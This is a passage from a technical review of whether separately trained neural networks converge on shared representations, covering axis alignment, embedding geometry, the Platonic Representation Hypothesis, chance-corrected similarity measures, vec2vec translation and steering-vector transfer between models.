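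Until someone resolves this, the raw match of 0.9 is not good evidence that the models share features, and the unrotated SAE's failure is better evidence that their coordinates differ.

### Special axes and shared axes

The Adam optimizer tends to line up large features with the coordinate axes. If every run put the same features on axes, two runs would differ mainly in the order and sign of the axes, not by a random rotation. McCann does not discuss Adam, but does check for a reordering.

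Two of McCann's tests for randomness cannot rule out that the fitted rotation only reorders the axes. The first test measures the rotation's distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries). This was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about 32. In the second test, the eigenvalues were spread evenly around the unit circle, as they are for a random rotation. But moving every coordinate one place along, and the last one to the front, only reorders the axes, and it gives a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues.

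The distance to the nearest reordering is more informative. It would be 0 if two runs had the same axes in a different order, and about 23 if half of those axes also had their signs flipped. McCann found 29.6, which is about what a random rotation gives.

This is compatible with what Adam does, because an axis can be special in both runs without representing the same feature in each. An axis might line up with a feature for code in one run and a feature for punctuation in the other. Both residual streams would have heavy-tailed coordinates, but no reordering of the coordinates would make the streams match.

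More sensitive tests do find a little agreement between axes. Sweeney compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and two separately pretrained versions of TinyLlama. Matching all the axes of one model to those of the other gave predictions on held-out data that were worse than guessing the average. Only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the coordinates kept the same match across different sets of prompts. Half a percent of Pythia's 512 coordinates would be about three axes, and matching those perfectly would lower McCann's distance only from 29.6 to 29.5.

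de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared Pythia-160M with 12 other models, including a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. They recorded the activations for 627 sentences and paired each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of the other. On held-out sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign for every pair of models. A rotation fitted to line up the axes did far better than either.

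They also followed pairs of Pythia models with different seeds through training. The advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Training therefore produces most of the advantage, and they suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible cause.

Axes match much more closely between models that share a starting point. When Sweeney compared models fine-tuned from the same base, 96 to 100 percent of the coordinates kept their positions. Such models inherit this agreement from their base, so it is not evidence of independent convergence.

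### Token embeddings within a model family

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compares models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Models in each family use the same tokens, so each token can be matched across models. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens, calculated the cosine between the embeddings of every pair in each model, and correlated the roughly 200 million cosines from one model with those from another. The correlations were high between most models within a family, although their embeddings had different numbers of dimensions.

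Two groups of models were exceptions. In the larger Llama 3 models, which learn separate embeddings and unembeddings, the unembeddings matched those of other models but the token embeddings did not. Gemma 2 models also had low correlations. The researchers have no explanation for either exception.

One study compared local geometry by reconstructing each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Rotating, rescaling or shifting the whole space does not change these weights. For most tokens, including those of Gemma 2, the weights were very similar across models.

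Some tokens showed no similarity at all. The researchers suspect that these are barely trained tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". If so, these tokens are a natural control, because they had the same architecture and tokenizer as the others and differ mainly in how much the models learned about them.

However, the models in a family are not fully independent. The researchers assume that the models' training data overlap heavily, and the comparison does not measure how much of the agreement would remain if they were trained on different data.

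### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. In their main test, they gave a vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model the matching captions. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision model.

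The highest score was 0.16, with *k* = 10, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 0.01 here (*k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs). The agreement is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

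Chance agreement is a bigger problem for CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's score for unrelated vectors grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For independent Gaussian vectors with equal variance in all directions, the score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.8 with 4,096 dimensions (*d*) and 1,024 inputs (*n*). Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but wider models still tend to look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

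Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which image goes with which caption. After each shuffle, they recalculate the best score across all layers, then set a threshold that only 5 percent of these shuffled scores exceed. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, a perfect score stays at 1, and scores in between are rescaled.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's capability.

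| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still positive, so the correction weakens the evidence that the overall geometry converges but does not rule it out.

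*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the neighbour comparison with up to a million images and captions, and finds that the link between agreement and language ability weakens as the set grows. The paper concludes that the models share only a coarse structure. For example, they tend to group pictures of animals together but differ in which animals they place closest to each other.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that part of the fall in the scores comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of about 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001 percent of a million, so two models must match on much finer distinctions to get the same score. The score expected by chance also falls by a factor of about 1,000. A low score on a million inputs could therefore be many times the chance level even though the models share almost none of their closest neighbours.

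### Shared relations without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper connects all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that joins every point with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. After the same shuffling correction, this score also generally rose with the models' capability.

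But a minimum spanning tree is partly a local measure, because it always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, provided that no two distances are equal. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that the overlap between trees mostly reflects agreement about each point's single nearest neighbour. The remaining links also overlapped more than expected by chance, but this overlap did not clearly increase with model size.

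You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links and the distances to shared neighbours to agree between the models. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log *r*|/τ), where *r* is the ratio of its lengths in the two models after both are put on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. A link that is twice as long in one model gets a weight of 0.5 when τ = 1, while a link whose lengths differ by 1 percent gets about 0.37 when τ = 0.01.

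As τ fell, agreement weakened and the improvement with capability flattened out. The strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, is too strict to be informative, because a difference of 1 percent reduces a link's weight to almost nothing. The gradual decline at the looser settings is better evidence that models agree about neighbours more than about distances.

A claim that "dog" is among the closest words to "cat" is more likely to hold in another model than a claim that their cosine similarity is 0.8.

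### Translating without a list of pairs

Most alignment methods require matched pairs of vectors, one from each model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate between text encoders without such pairs. A text encoder turns a whole passage into one vector. Vec2vec uses an adapter for each encoder and a shared translator to map these vectors into a common space, where different encoders' vectors for the same text end up almost in the same place.

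In one test, the researchers translated another encoder's vectors into the space of an encoder called GTR, using batches of 8,192 passages. For each translated vector, they ranked all the real GTR vectors by similarity to it and noted where the correct one ranked.

| Method | Average cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
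| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,097 and put the correct vector first about once in 8,192 attempts. The ranks are much stronger evidence than the cosines. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, reached a cosine of 0.70 without finding the right passages. A large component shared by all GTR vectors could produce a cosine that high.

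The result shows that the arrangement of the points contains enough information to match them across the two spaces without known pairs. No method could do this if the two arrangements were unrelated. However, these figures come from passages in the same dataset that vec2vec was trained on. The encoders are also trained to produce vectors that can be compared, whereas a language model's vectors only have to support its predictions. And because vec2vec learns its adapters and translator, its success does not show that the spaces differ only by a rotation.

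### Where agreement can come from

Shuffling the pairs tests whether two sets of vectors are completely unrelated, which is easy to rule out when both models receive the same sentences. Even untrained transformers pass on information about their input tokens, so two of them could both place sentences that share many words close together. A comparison with untrained models of the same architecture would show how much of the similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture.

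Comparing images with captions largely avoids this problem, because the two models receive different kinds of input. But the models can still resemble each other because text and images contain some of the same patterns. For example, people write about cats and dogs together and also photograph them together. Picozzi tested one version of this explanation by comparing the average distances from two language models with those of a vision model trained without language. The rank correlation was 0.39, and 84 percent of the association remained after controlling for how often words occur together in text. Word co-occurrence alone therefore does not explain the association, though other regularities common to images and text might.

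A geometry can be meaningful even if models share it because they were trained on similar data. If meaning comes from how people use words, as the distributional hypothesis claims, then similar training text should lead models to agree. But when models share data, each model that agrees can't be counted as an independent piece of evidence. Yao and colleagues add that agreement always concerns a particular set of inputs, so two models can agree on Wikipedia captions but differ on computer code.

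Agreement also doesn't show that the models use the geometry they share. Two models could place the same sentences close together along directions that neither model's later layers use. The better test is to move a vector from one model into another and check whether it has the expected effect.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* includes such a test. The researchers used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map between the unembeddings of two models, then used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. The transferred vectors could steer the larger model on behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Strictly, steering vectors need the inverse transpose of a linear map fitted to unembeddings. The two are the same for a rotation, so the method should work best when the spaces differ by little more than a rotation and an overall scale.

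McCann's steering experiments took vectors from one Pythia model and added them to another without rotating them first. The vectors, which represented sentiment, the size of numbers and a preference between names, changed the second model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's, though not necessarily in the intended way. McCann predicts that the vectors would transfer properly if they were rotated first, but did not test this.

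*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applies this kind of test to models trained separately on different languages. It projects a hidden vector from one model into another's residual stream and checks whether the second model can use it for a new task. If it can, the shared geometry must include some structure that the second model's own weights use.
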